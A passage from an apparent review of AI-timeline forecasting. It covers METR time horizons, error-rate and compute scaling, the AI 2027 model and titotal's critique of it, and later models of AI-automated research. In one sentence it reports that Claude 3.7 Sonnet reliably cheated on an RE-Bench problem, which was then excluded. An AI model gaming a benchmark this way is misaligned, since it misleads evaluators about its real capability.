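The constant-hazard and logistic curves nearly agree on short tasks but differ widely on long ones. Ord plotted the constant-hazard curve over METR's results for six agents and found that it fitted some better than the logistic curve and others worse. He prefers the constant-hazard curve because it has one parameter instead of two, but he calls the evidence suggestive and did not test the fit formally.

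The model also explains why METR found almost the same doubling time for 50% and 80% horizons. The 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, so both double whenever *λ* halves. A 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so at seven months per doubling it reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

An infinite horizon, on this model, requires *λ* to be exactly zero. The agent could never make a fatal mistake, however long the task. That makes a singularity look very unlikely, but the conclusion depends on the hazard rate staying constant through the task, and for people it doesn't seem to. The people in METR's data succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate would give them 6% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve, but at twelve hours they were still above 20%. (Ord's paper gives 6% for twelve hours, which is what one gets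 by halving the success rate with each doubling of length instead of each added 1.5 hours. The human results are further from the model than he reports.)

People may be better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Ord also notes more mundane explanations. For example, the data mix people of different ability, and the strongest account for a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer, so the average success rate falls slowly even if each person's hazard rate is constant.

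The infinite-horizon argument would be much more plausible if agents learned to recover from mistakes. An agent with a 10% chance of failing in each hour has a 50% horizon of 6.6 hours. If the chance of failing instead starts at 10% and halves every hour, the agent completes even arbitrarily long tasks about 81% of the time. Its 50% and 80% horizons are then both infinite, although the two agents are equally reliable in the first hour. A gradual improvement in recovery could therefore make the horizon infinite at a finite date.

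Experiments on simple tasks show models moving towards an error rate that falls during a task, though they began with one that rose. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of those answering without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Their error rate rose as the task went on, partly because they saw their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted more errors in the record of past turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in larger models. Models that reason before answering avoided this effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Their steadier error rate lengthens the horizon a great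 deal, but an infinite horizon needs an error rate that falls during the task.

### What falling error rates imply

The same paper works out how accuracy on single steps translates into a horizon. If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, and any error ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. Setting this to one half gives a horizon of

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}\approx\frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

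steps, where *ε* = 1 − *p* is the error rate.

| Accuracy per step | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in steps | 7 | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points, and raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a point, but each multiplies the horizon by ten. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can appear to stall on short tests while horizons keep growing exponentially.

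Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so the doubling time shrinks only if the error rate halves faster and faster. If the error rate halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months. Because the horizon is a hyperbola in *p*, it would grow superexponentially if accuracy rose linearly. For example, if accuracy rose from 90% by one percentage point a year, the horizon would double after five years, double again after another two and a half, and become infinite after ten. But accuracy rarely rises in a straight line all the way to 100%.

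Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a reason to expect a steady pace. Errors typically fall as a power of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Let *C* be effective compute, *m* the power and *T*c the time in which *C* doubles. Then

$$\varepsilon\propto C^{-m},\qquad C\propto 2^{t/T_c}\quad\Rightarrow\quad H\propto\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\propto 2^{mt/T_c}$$

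and the horizon doubles every *T*c/*m*, which is constant. Exponentially growing compute gives an exponentially growing horizon and nothing faster.

The formula explains the shape of METR's trend better than its speed. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law for language models, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Training compute grows fourfold a year at the fast end of the range that Kwa and colleagues cite. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better algorithms add a factor of 3.5 a year. At those rates, effective compute grows 14-fold a year, and a 90-fold increase takes about 20 months. METR measured a doubling time of seven months, so something else must have reduced errors on these tasks. Agent training is an obvious candidate.

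Faster growth is possible within this framework if *m* rises. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements raise *m* by helping large training runs more than small ones. If *m* rose linearly while compute grew exponentially, the logarithm of the horizon would grow quadratically. The doubling time would shrink, but the horizon would never become infinite.

### Slower growth in compute

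The power law also implies that the horizon will grow more slowly if compute does. In March 2025, Kokotajlo said this counted against his own forecast, because companies cannot keep increasing their spending at the same rate. The compute used to train leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2 in 2019, and Kwa and colleagues doubted there was room for many more such increases within five years. They expected better algorithms to make up part of the shortfall.

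Whitfill and colleagues are more pessimistic, because in their model algorithms depend on compute too. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If both the compute for training and the compute for experiments grow at half the old rate, algorithms soon improve at half the old rate as well. This gives a simple rule:

$$\text{future horizon growth}=\text{past horizon growth}\times\frac{\text{future compute growth}}{\text{past compute growth}}$$

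Growth here means the exponential rate, so halving the growth rate of compute doubles the doubling time. They checked one part of the model on two language model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose roughly linearly with compute, flattening somewhat at the top. They estimated many of those horizons from other benchmarks and do not consider the result decisive.

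They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability the same horizon arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. The dates are probably too late, since they start from the long-run trend, and OpenAI's o3 was already above that trend in 2025. The proportional rule doesn't depend on these dates, but it assumes that research labour, human or AI, isn't what limits progress in algorithms. That assumption rules out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

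Such a slowdown in compute growth could hide the shrinking doubling time that the skills argument predicts. Under the 10% rule, the doubling time halves after about 6.6 doublings, when a 15-minute horizon has grown to 24 hours. If compute growth had also halved by then, and the two effects multiply, the doubling time would be back at its original 4.5 months. Keeping it there would require compute growth to halve again over the next two and a half years.

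## The AI 2027 timelines model and the dispute over it

Lifland and Jurkovic's first model, time-horizon extension, gives each kind of growth a probability instead of settling whether the doubling time will shrink. They estimated the other inputs and ran a simulation that turned these guesses into a range of dates for the superhuman coder. Their second model, benchmarks and gaps, uses the same curve for only part of its forecast.

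Under the AI 2027 model's full definition, a company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies for every human research engineer it employs, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI has to carry out experiments but does not have to decide which ones are worth running. The forecasts also assume that no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply problem interferes.

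### From a 15-minute horizon to a date

The table gives the central estimates for the time-horizon-extension model, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Input | Jurkovic | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that the doubling time stays constant | 50% | 45% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time | 40% | 45% |
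| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 1.5 work months (16 hours to 2 work years) | 10 work years (1 month to 1,200 years) |
| Extra time to make it fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |
| Speed-up of algorithmic research once it arrives | 5.5 times (2 to 20) | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) |

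Lifland and Jurkovic chose their doubling time as a compromise between METR's figure of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and two shorter ones, 3.5 months since 2024 and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

Lifland and Jurkovic chose very different thresholds because they compared AI with different people. Lifland thought an AI could probably automate large coding projects once it could do work that takes the best engineers six months. He then raised that figure to ten years because METR's tasks come with better feedback than real work, and because METR timed people new to the code, who took five to 18 times as long as usual to fix problems in METR's own software. Jurkovic started from the people METR had timed, whose own horizon was only about 90 minutes. He thought an AI might beat people at many coding tasks long before it could do ten-year ones, and he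 expected a one-month horizon to be enough to automate much of AI research with a little human help.

Each run of the model uses a randomly chosen kind of growth and draws the uncertain quantities from lognormal distributions, in which half the central value and twice the central value are equally likely. The model calculates how long the horizon takes to reach the threshold, adds the months needed to make the AI fast and cheap, shortens the total to account for AI's help with research, and subtracts the internal lead. Thousands of runs give a distribution of dates.

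### A speed-up applied to every curve

The allowance for AI's help with research applies whichever kind of growth the computer has picked. The code counts progress in "2024-months", meaning the progress that AI makes in a month at the 2024 pace. Let *p* be the progress since the start of the run and *p*_f the total needed for a superhuman coder. According to titotal, who worked the equations out from the code, the speed of algorithmic research *v* rises exponentially from *m*₀ at the start, about 1.1, to *m*_f at the end. The forecasters credit algorithms with half of all AI progress and compute with the other half, which AI does not speed up. The overall pace is therefore the average of *v* and one:

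$$v(p)=m_0\left(\frac{m_f}{m_0}\right)^{p/p_f},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{1+v(p)}{2}$$

The code steps through this a day at a time. Integrating it instead gives the calendar time *t* as a share of *p*_f:

$$\frac{t}{p_f}=2\left[1-\frac{\ln\frac{1+m_f}{1+m_0}}{\ln\frac{m_f}{m_0}}\right]$$

With Lifland's central estimates, this comes to 52%, so AI's help cuts the wait roughly in half. With Jurkovic's, it comes to 60%. The next table shows each step from April 2025 under Lifland's central estimates.

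| Months from the start | Each doubling 10% longer | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon reaches 10 work years | 168 | 73 | 37 |
| Adding time for cost and speed | 172 | 77 | 41 |
| After the research speed-up | 90 | 40 | 21 |
| Subtracting the internal lead | 89 | 39 | 20 |
| Date | 2032 | mid-2028 | end of 2026 |

The code also slows progress after 2029, which would push the first of these dates later. Lifland's simulated median was August 2027, between the dates for constant and shrinking doubling times. Central estimates don't always give the same date as a full simulation, but the forecasters checked this in their late 2025 reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (AI Futures Notes), and found little difference.

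The choice between a constant and a shrinking doubling time moves the date by about a year and a half. The research speed-up brings the date forward by about three years if the doubling time is constant and by more than a year and a half if it shrinks.

### Benchmarks and gaps

The second model begins with the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. The forecasters defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average with eight hours per problem. They left out two of the seven problems, one because luck played too large a part and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

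From there, the time horizon has to grow until AI can do month-long coding projects that come with clear instructions and automatic tests. The forecasters then add the time needed to close six gaps between such projects and the real job. Lifland's central estimates, again in 2024-months, were 3 for handling large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 1.4 for working on several projects at once, 1.7 for learning a company's own work, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. These total 24.5 months, compared with 18 for the growth in time horizon.

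This model therefore depends much less on the shape of the curve. The central estimates put the horizon at under three hours when AI saturates RE-Bench and the target at about 90 hours, only five doublings away. If the first doubling takes three months, all five take 15 months at a constant rate and 12 under the 10% rule. The model's dates depend more on the six gaps, for which the forecasters had little data. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch estimated the same gaps at about 62 months in total, two and a half times Lifland's figure. The research speed-up matters here too; titotal found that removing it moved Lifland's median four years later.

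Lifland gave this model significantly more weight than time-horizon extension because he preferred to estimate the gaps directly rather than allow for them by raising the horizon threshold.

### The dates

Each cell shows the median year for the superhuman coder, with the 80% interval in brackets.

| Forecast | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | none |
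| Time-horizon extension, May 2025 | none | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | none | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | none |
| All things considered, April 2025 | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The bottom row includes each forecaster's own adjustment for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. None of these overall medians was 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028, although the scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. According to a footnote on the scenario's front page, quoted in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the story showed something like the authors' mode, their single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. One author explained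 there that it had been too late to rewrite the story to take place a year later.

The mode comes before the median because the distributions have a long tail of late dates. A superhuman coder could arrive decades after the median date, but not nearly as far before it. In Lifland's original time-horizon model, the most likely year was 2026, even earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario.

Lifland's May 2025 revision moved the time-horizon median by 18 months and the benchmarks-and-gaps median by 15. Peter Johnson, an outside critic who had examined the code, suggested or inspired all the changes. The largest change assumed diminishing returns to research, so that each further step of progress requires total research effort to double. This alone added 13 months to the time-horizon forecast. Letting the doubling time start to shrink later added another five months. In the revised model, it shrinks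 from the start in only 25% of runs.

### Missing uncertainty and the 15-nanosecond start

titotal published their critique in June 2025, having written most of it before the revision appeared. Besides the fixed reduction fraction *α*, they objected to the single value for the starting horizon.

The criticism of *α* was fair, but when Lifland let *α* vary, the medians moved by only one month, because the faster and slower draws nearly cancelled out. The central value matters more. Lowering it from 10% to 5% delays Lifland's ten-year threshold by 14 months before any research speed-up. AI Futures Notes accepts that some uncertainty in the starting horizon might be reasonable but expects it to have little effect. Doubling the starting value removes one doubling, and halving it adds one. Before any research speed-up, either change moves Lifland's date by 4.5 months with a constant doubling time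 and by less than a month under the 10% rule. The shift is large, at about 20 months, only in the one run in ten where doublings get longer, so the median should barely move.

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the doubling time as of March 2025 and projected it forward. This also drew criticism from titotal, who thought they should have estimated the long-term doubling time, since a trend can run fast for a year or two and then return to normal. The forecasters responded by clarifying that they meant 4.5 months as a long-term rate. By December 2025 they had also raised their central estimate to between 5.5 and 6 months, which lengthens the time needed to reach any given horizon by 22% to 33%, before accounting for any research speed-up.

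In the best-known test of the model, the Reddit user mambo-12345 changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035. At a constant 4.5 months each, the 36 or so extra doublings would take more than 13 years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, they add only eight months to Lifland's estimate, because the horizon still becomes infinite at 45 months.

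The forecasters reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling, as the section on the mathematics explains. That is a reasonable way to read the curve, but the code did not make this adjustment or warn users who changed the horizon alone. Lifland's revised model partly fixes this by tying the chance of shrinking doubling times to the horizon, but a user who starts from a much lower horizon still has to extend the list of probabilities by hand.

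### Faster growth in the "exponential" case

The research speed-up applies to every run, so the horizon grows superexponentially in calendar time even in runs that the forecasters labelled exponential. With Lifland's central estimates and a doubling time nominally fixed at 4.5 months, a doubling takes 4.3 calendar months at the start and about one month by the time the horizon reaches ten work years. This is why titotal objected to the label "exponential".

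AI Futures Notes treats this as a problem of communication. The forecasters meant that growth was exponential in relation to effective compute, and they corrected their supplement to say that the label applied before accounting for the speed-up from automated research. The 45% or 50% probability of "exponential" growth was never the probability that METR's trend would simply continue, because even runs in the slowest category, where each doubling needs 10% more progress than the last, include that speed-up.

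titotal also thought that the revision handled the shrinking badly. By their reading, about 90% of the revised runs eventually have shrinking doubling times, but many start out exponential, and they could see no reason for a delayed start. A recent acceleration in METR's data can't support shrinking that has yet to begin. Lifland's reason is that the arguments for shrinking doubling times are stronger at long horizons. The delay fits those arguments better than the original rule did, though it rests on judgement about when they begin to apply.

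### Running the model backwards

titotal tested the model's formula for the speed of AI research against the past by running the simulation backwards from 2025. The formula implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

The exponential formula for *v* is at fault because *v* falls below one and towards zero going back in time, which implies that past researchers were slower than researchers with no AI. titotal calculated that for the same formula to give a speed-up of 1.1 in 2025 and none in 2022, the final speed-up would have to be only 1.17, so a superhuman coder would have almost no effect on research.

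The forecasters traced this to a bug. Lifland had meant the part of the multiplier above one to grow exponentially, with the one added back afterwards:

$$v(p)=1+(m_0-1)\left(\frac{m_f-1}{m_0-1}\right)^{p/p_f}$$

In this version *v* never drops below one. Halfway to a superhuman coder, Lifland's values give a speed-up of 1.87 instead of 3.06. In the worked example above, the wait becomes 65% of *p*_f instead of 52%, which adds about ten months with a constant doubling time and about five under the 10% rule. In the full simulation, the correction moved the median by about nine months. Lifland says his intent is clear from the code, which stored each multiplier with one already subtracted.

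The corrected formula roughly matches the forecasters' estimates of how much AI sped up research in earlier years. This test is weaker than it may look because the estimates came from six people, most of them connected with the project, and AI Futures Notes acknowledges that there are no direct measurements to compare them with.

titotal had also run the time horizon backwards and compared it with METR's results. Before the fix, the exponential case fitted the past loosely and the superexponential case badly. After it, the superexponential case fitted much better and the exponential case worse. The forecasters put the good fit largely down to luck, as they had not tried the exercise before publishing. They also give little weight to models before GPT-3.5, whose horizons come from METR's very short SWAA tasks. That is a defensible choice, but it removes much of the long-term record that a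 backward run is supposed to test.

### The RE-Bench fit

The benchmarks-and-gaps write-up fits a logistic curve, which levels off towards a ceiling, to the best RE-Bench scores over time and projects saturation in 2026. titotal made two objections to the curve.

They pointed out that early data on such a curve are very weak evidence of where it will level off. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the fitted curve had almost stopped rising. Lifland and Jurkovic had instead assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, well above the 1.5 they counted as saturation, and reported that changing it by 0.25 either way moved the date by about half a year. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. The forecasters based their assumption on METR's estimates of the best possible scores, which average 1.67, and on scores people had already reached. The best AI score was about 0.6, while one in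 ten human attempts scored about 1.22 or more. Higher scores were clearly possible on the benchmark, but human scores are no guide to when AI would reach them.

titotal's other objection was that the simulation never used the fitted curve. Each forecaster typed in a range of dates, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first accused the forecasters of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then withdrew the accusation and apologised on finding them in a table. They still thought that readers would assume the curve had supplied the dates.

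AI Futures Notes replies that the ranges were informed by the fit but not taken directly from it, and that adjusting a fit by judgement is good practice. The forecasters have since added a sentence saying so. Jurkovic's adjustment is hard to follow, because the supplement says the fit was probably a little too fast, given that METR had reported no new record in early 2025, yet Jurkovic's dates are earlier than the fit's.

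titotal noticed, too, that the model assumes a shorter doubling time at saturation, about three months, partly because growth might be superexponential. It then uses the shorter time in the exponential runs as well. The forecasters agreed that this was not ideal. They also largely accepted titotal's view that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and dropped it from their next model.

### The published graph

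Next to the scenario, the AI 2027 website showed METR's data with a steep curve through it into 2027. In the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the simulations used 10%. The graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out METR's two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The forecasters told titotal that such short horizons were not meaningful. titotal found that odd, since they had kept GPT-3.5, at eight seconds, but dropped GPT-3, at two.

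Neither model had produced the curve. Lifland confirmed to titotal that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. By then, Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote the scenario's text, had posted versions of the curve with newer AI models added. Alexander presented the new results as support for one of the group's predictions. Kokotajlo called them consistent with the superexponential prediction but warned that it was far too early to tell.

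The forecasters later discovered that the curve also did not match its caption. A bug had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon, rather than the horizon itself, 15% easier. Between eight seconds and a few work years, the horizon doubles about 20 times but its logarithm doubles only a few times, so the 15% change applied far less often. The published curve was at the edge of the range of simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, with higher horizons in 2025 and similar ones by early 2027.

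AI Futures Notes apologises for the bug and agrees that the forecasters should have either used a real run or labelled the graph more clearly. It also argues that the mistake made their case look weaker than it was. The model's central run was lower in 2025 than the published curve, so new results that matched the curve were ahead of the model. This is a fair point about the speed of growth in 2025, but it does not make the graph a good test of superexponential growth. The forecasters accept that the new results were mostly evidence about the doubling time.

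One such result can settle little, because the doubling time it implies depends on the starting date. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, up from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, that increase implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the old trend. Measured from April, when the simulations began with the same 15-minute horizon, it implies about four months.

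### What the corrections changed

The forecasters paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a bounty scheme for criticism. They also added a disclaimer to the supplement that the forecast relies substantially on intuition and is highly uncertain. The changes prompted by the two critics, along with a few small improvements of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

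They did not concede the central question, and now think the 45% probability they gave superexponential growth was too low. They base this on the conceptual reasons covered in the previous section, not on the recent speed-up in METR's data. They defend the 10% rule more cautiously, as a simple curve that reaches infinity and roughly fits both the past and their intuitions.

Lifland tested the last of these by estimating how hard it would be to achieve certain increases in horizon, before working out what his estimates implied for the curve. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave an *α* of about 7%. Comparing the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years gave about 30%. By his intuition, then, the rule bends the curve too sharply at short horizons and not sharply enough at long ones. He looked for a better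 curve that was similarly simple but did not find one.

### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal's complaint went beyond the errors. In physics, they wrote, people want a model to have a strong conceptual basis or a good match with existing data before they base decisions on it, and they thought this one had neither. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal counted nine parameters in the time-horizon model and about five more in the other. To show how loosely the data constrain a forecast, they drew six curves that could each claim to fit it. The dates for a superhuman coder ran from mid-2026 to never. They had no objection to rough models as an exercise, but they had seen people make life decisions on the strength of this one, and feared that its graphs and code made it look more rigorous than it was.

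The forecasters liked the six curves and said the passage would have suited their own blog, but they disagree about what follows from it. They argue that people have to act on some view of when powerful AI will arrive, even if they never put a number on it. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which takes years at the start and brings its benefits over a career. That person is in effect assuming that powerful AI is far away if they ignore it as too speculative, or that it may be close if they avoid every long commitment. The forecasters would rather form such views with a model plus intuition than with intuition alone. They compare their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which armed forces find useful even though no one expects a real war to follow the script.

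titotal recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agree, but Lifland points out that the phrase can mean very different things. Spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years would lead to very different plans from giving some weight to AI company researchers who expect it soon.

Each side is partly right about the number of parameters. The forecasters did not fit their parameters to METR's 11 points, so this is not ordinary overfitting. They chose most of the parameters by judgement, and say that they would otherwise have made the same adjustments in their heads, where no one could check them. The record partly supports this, since Johnson and titotal could find the mistakes only because the code was public. But fixing those mistakes and improving the model moved the median by 27 months without any new evidence about AI. A reader who had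 treated August 2027 as a measurement would have been badly misled, and would have had more to revise than one who had concluded only that 2027 was a serious possibility.

The forecasters say another reason to build such models is that a simulation makes predictions about the years before a superhuman coder arrives, so people can start checking it early. To do that, readers need to see the model's actual runs, which the 2025 graph did not show. The group's replacement model starts its simulations in 2012, so readers can also compare its runs with the past.

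## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Both models from April 2025 multiplied the speed of research by a factor representing AI's help, whichever curve the simulation had drawn. Later models represent this help as a feedback loop. AI raises research output, and the research makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute. The next AI then has a longer time horizon and helps more. This loop can shorten the time horizon's doubling time even if long tasks need as many new skills as short ones.

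### When the loop keeps itself going

Most of these models share an equation from the economics of growth. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, *R* research output, and *θ* a measure of how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=R\,S^{1-\theta}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}=\frac{R}{S^{\theta}}$$

The right-hand form gives the growth rate of efficiency. As *S* rises, research output must rise too, just to keep that rate steady.

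A single boost from AI therefore speeds up software progress only temporarily. Suppose research output has long been doubling every year, and AI then makes it permanently twice what it would otherwise have been. Software progress is twice as fast at first, but researchers reach the harder ideas sooner, so half of the extra speed is gone after seven months, whatever the value of *θ*. Software stays ahead of where it would have been without the boost, but its growth rate gradually returns to the old one.

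AI can keep accelerating research only if its contribution keeps growing. If AI does the research and its output rises with efficiency *S* as *S*ᵏ, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *S*^(*k*−*θ*). When *k* is larger than *θ*, each improvement speeds up the next, and efficiency reaches infinity on a definite date, as the time horizon does on the AI 2027 curve. When *k* is smaller, progress slows unless companies add people or chips. It is much easier to determine whether AI helps with research at all than whether *k* exceeds *θ*.

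### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the forecasters replaced both of their earlier models with a single one, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its first milestone is the automated coder. A company using 5% of its compute to run one could dismiss all its human coders and still work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. This requirement is weaker than the one for the superhuman coder, which must also run in large numbers at 30 times human speed.

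The time horizon in this model depends on effective compute, and only indirectly on the date. A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, here *d*, sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. When *d* is 0.9, the 10% rule applies to the logarithm of effective compute instead of time, so each doubling requires 10% less growth in that logarithm than the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite at a finite amount of effective compute, on a date that depends on how fast companies reach that amount. Slower growth in compute postpones the date, and AI's help with research brings it forward. When *d* is 1, every doubling requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, and the horizon never becomes infinite.

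The next table shows the effect of *d* alone, with effective compute growing at a constant rate and no feedback loop. It starts from GPT-5's 80% horizon in August 2025, which was 26 minutes, and assumes the first doubling takes 5.5 months, the forecasters' central estimate that winter. Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder was a horizon of three work years, and Lifland's is 125 work years.

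| *d* | Months to 3 work years | Months to 125 work years | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42 | 48 | 55 |
| 1 | 76 | 105 | never |
| 1.1 | 149 | 286 | never |

The thresholds are six months apart in the top row and more than 11 years apart in the bottom one.

In the full model, with Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, setting *d* to 1 delays the automated coder by five years, from 2029 to 2034. If the present doubling time is also cut to about four months, roughly the pace since companies began large-scale reinforcement learning, the date becomes 2030. Kokotajlo doubted that the other settings should stay fixed, because switching to an exponential also changes what a given horizon means, and therefore the threshold. The table's constant-growth calculation reaches three work years at the end of 2031, well before 2034. In the full model, compute and research staff grow more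 slowly in later years, and the speedup from AI is presumably too small to make up for it.

Kokotajlo preferred a *d* below 1 on theoretical grounds. He was inclined not to count the recent speed-up in METR's trend as evidence for this, because other benchmarks had also sped up, including ones that nobody expects to be superexponential.

After the automated coder, the feedback loop depends mainly on what the forecasters call research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human at this and can also do all the coding. The forecasters asked what would happen after full automation if only taste kept improving. In their median case, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter.

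### Why the rebuilt model gave later dates

With Lifland's median settings, the April 2025 time-horizon model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doubling times shrank and in September 2028 if they stayed constant. The new model's forecast is December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference between the January 2027 and December 2031 forecasts as follows.

| Change | Delay |
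|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Compute and research staff grow more slowly | about 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | about 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend | about 1 year |

The last row is the only one in which new measurements explain much of the delay. About 0.6 years of that delay came from 80% horizons rising more slowly than expected. The largest delay has two causes. The old model left out diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled research output would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, partly because of the interpolation bug described in the previous section and partly because of an optimistic choice of formula.

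This is a problem for anyone who used the 2025 dates. Most criticism had focused on the forecasters' assumptions about the curve, but their treatment of the feedback loop was a bigger source of error. They say the modelling changes shifted their views more than the evidence did.

Lifland also adjusted the new output. His settings gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2085.

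### A model without time horizons

Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's 2025 paper, thought the rebuilt model was far too sensitive to *d*, which alone can shift the predicted arrival of the automated coder by about two decades. He doubted that anyone could estimate the parameter precisely, because the time horizon is too loosely defined. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons.

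The model follows *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. This share rises with effective compute *E* along a logistic curve:

$$f=\frac{1}{1+(E_{1/2}/E)^{w}},\qquad R=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{a}C^{\,c}$$

*E*½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *w* sets how quickly automation spreads. *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so at 50% automation each of those tasks gets twice as many people, and at 90% it gets ten times as many. Research output *R* is then an input to the equation for software efficiency given earlier.

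The feedback loop is weak because the exponent *a* is small. At the middle of Kwa's ranges it is about 0.21, so ten times the labour raises research output by a factor of 1.6, and a hundred times the labour by 2.6. Most of the remaining growth in research output comes from compute for experiments. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Starting from the middle of his ranges and holding the January 2026 growth of compute and software constant gives late 2031, so the loop roughly offsets slower compute growth and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Software efficiency grows more slowly than an exponential in his simulations. Most runs reach between 1,000 and 10 million times the starting level by 2035, while the present fivefold growth a year would give about two million if it continued.

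Kwa made these assumptions deliberately conservative. In his model, AI never automates all research, and research taste is not modeled separately. He still concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. He built the model in about 15 hours using educated guesses for the parameter values, and he thinks testing it against past data isn't feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025. Still, the model establishes that an early-2030s date does not require superexponential growth in time horizons.

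### Capable AI and cheap AI

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research organisation GovAI, asks when AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute yields on those tasks. The distinction matters because a company with an AI able to do nearly every research task could still gain little if its chips can run only a few copies.

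Capability sets a ceiling on research. If AI labour were unlimited, *L* researchers could produce at most

$$R_{\max}=L\,(1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

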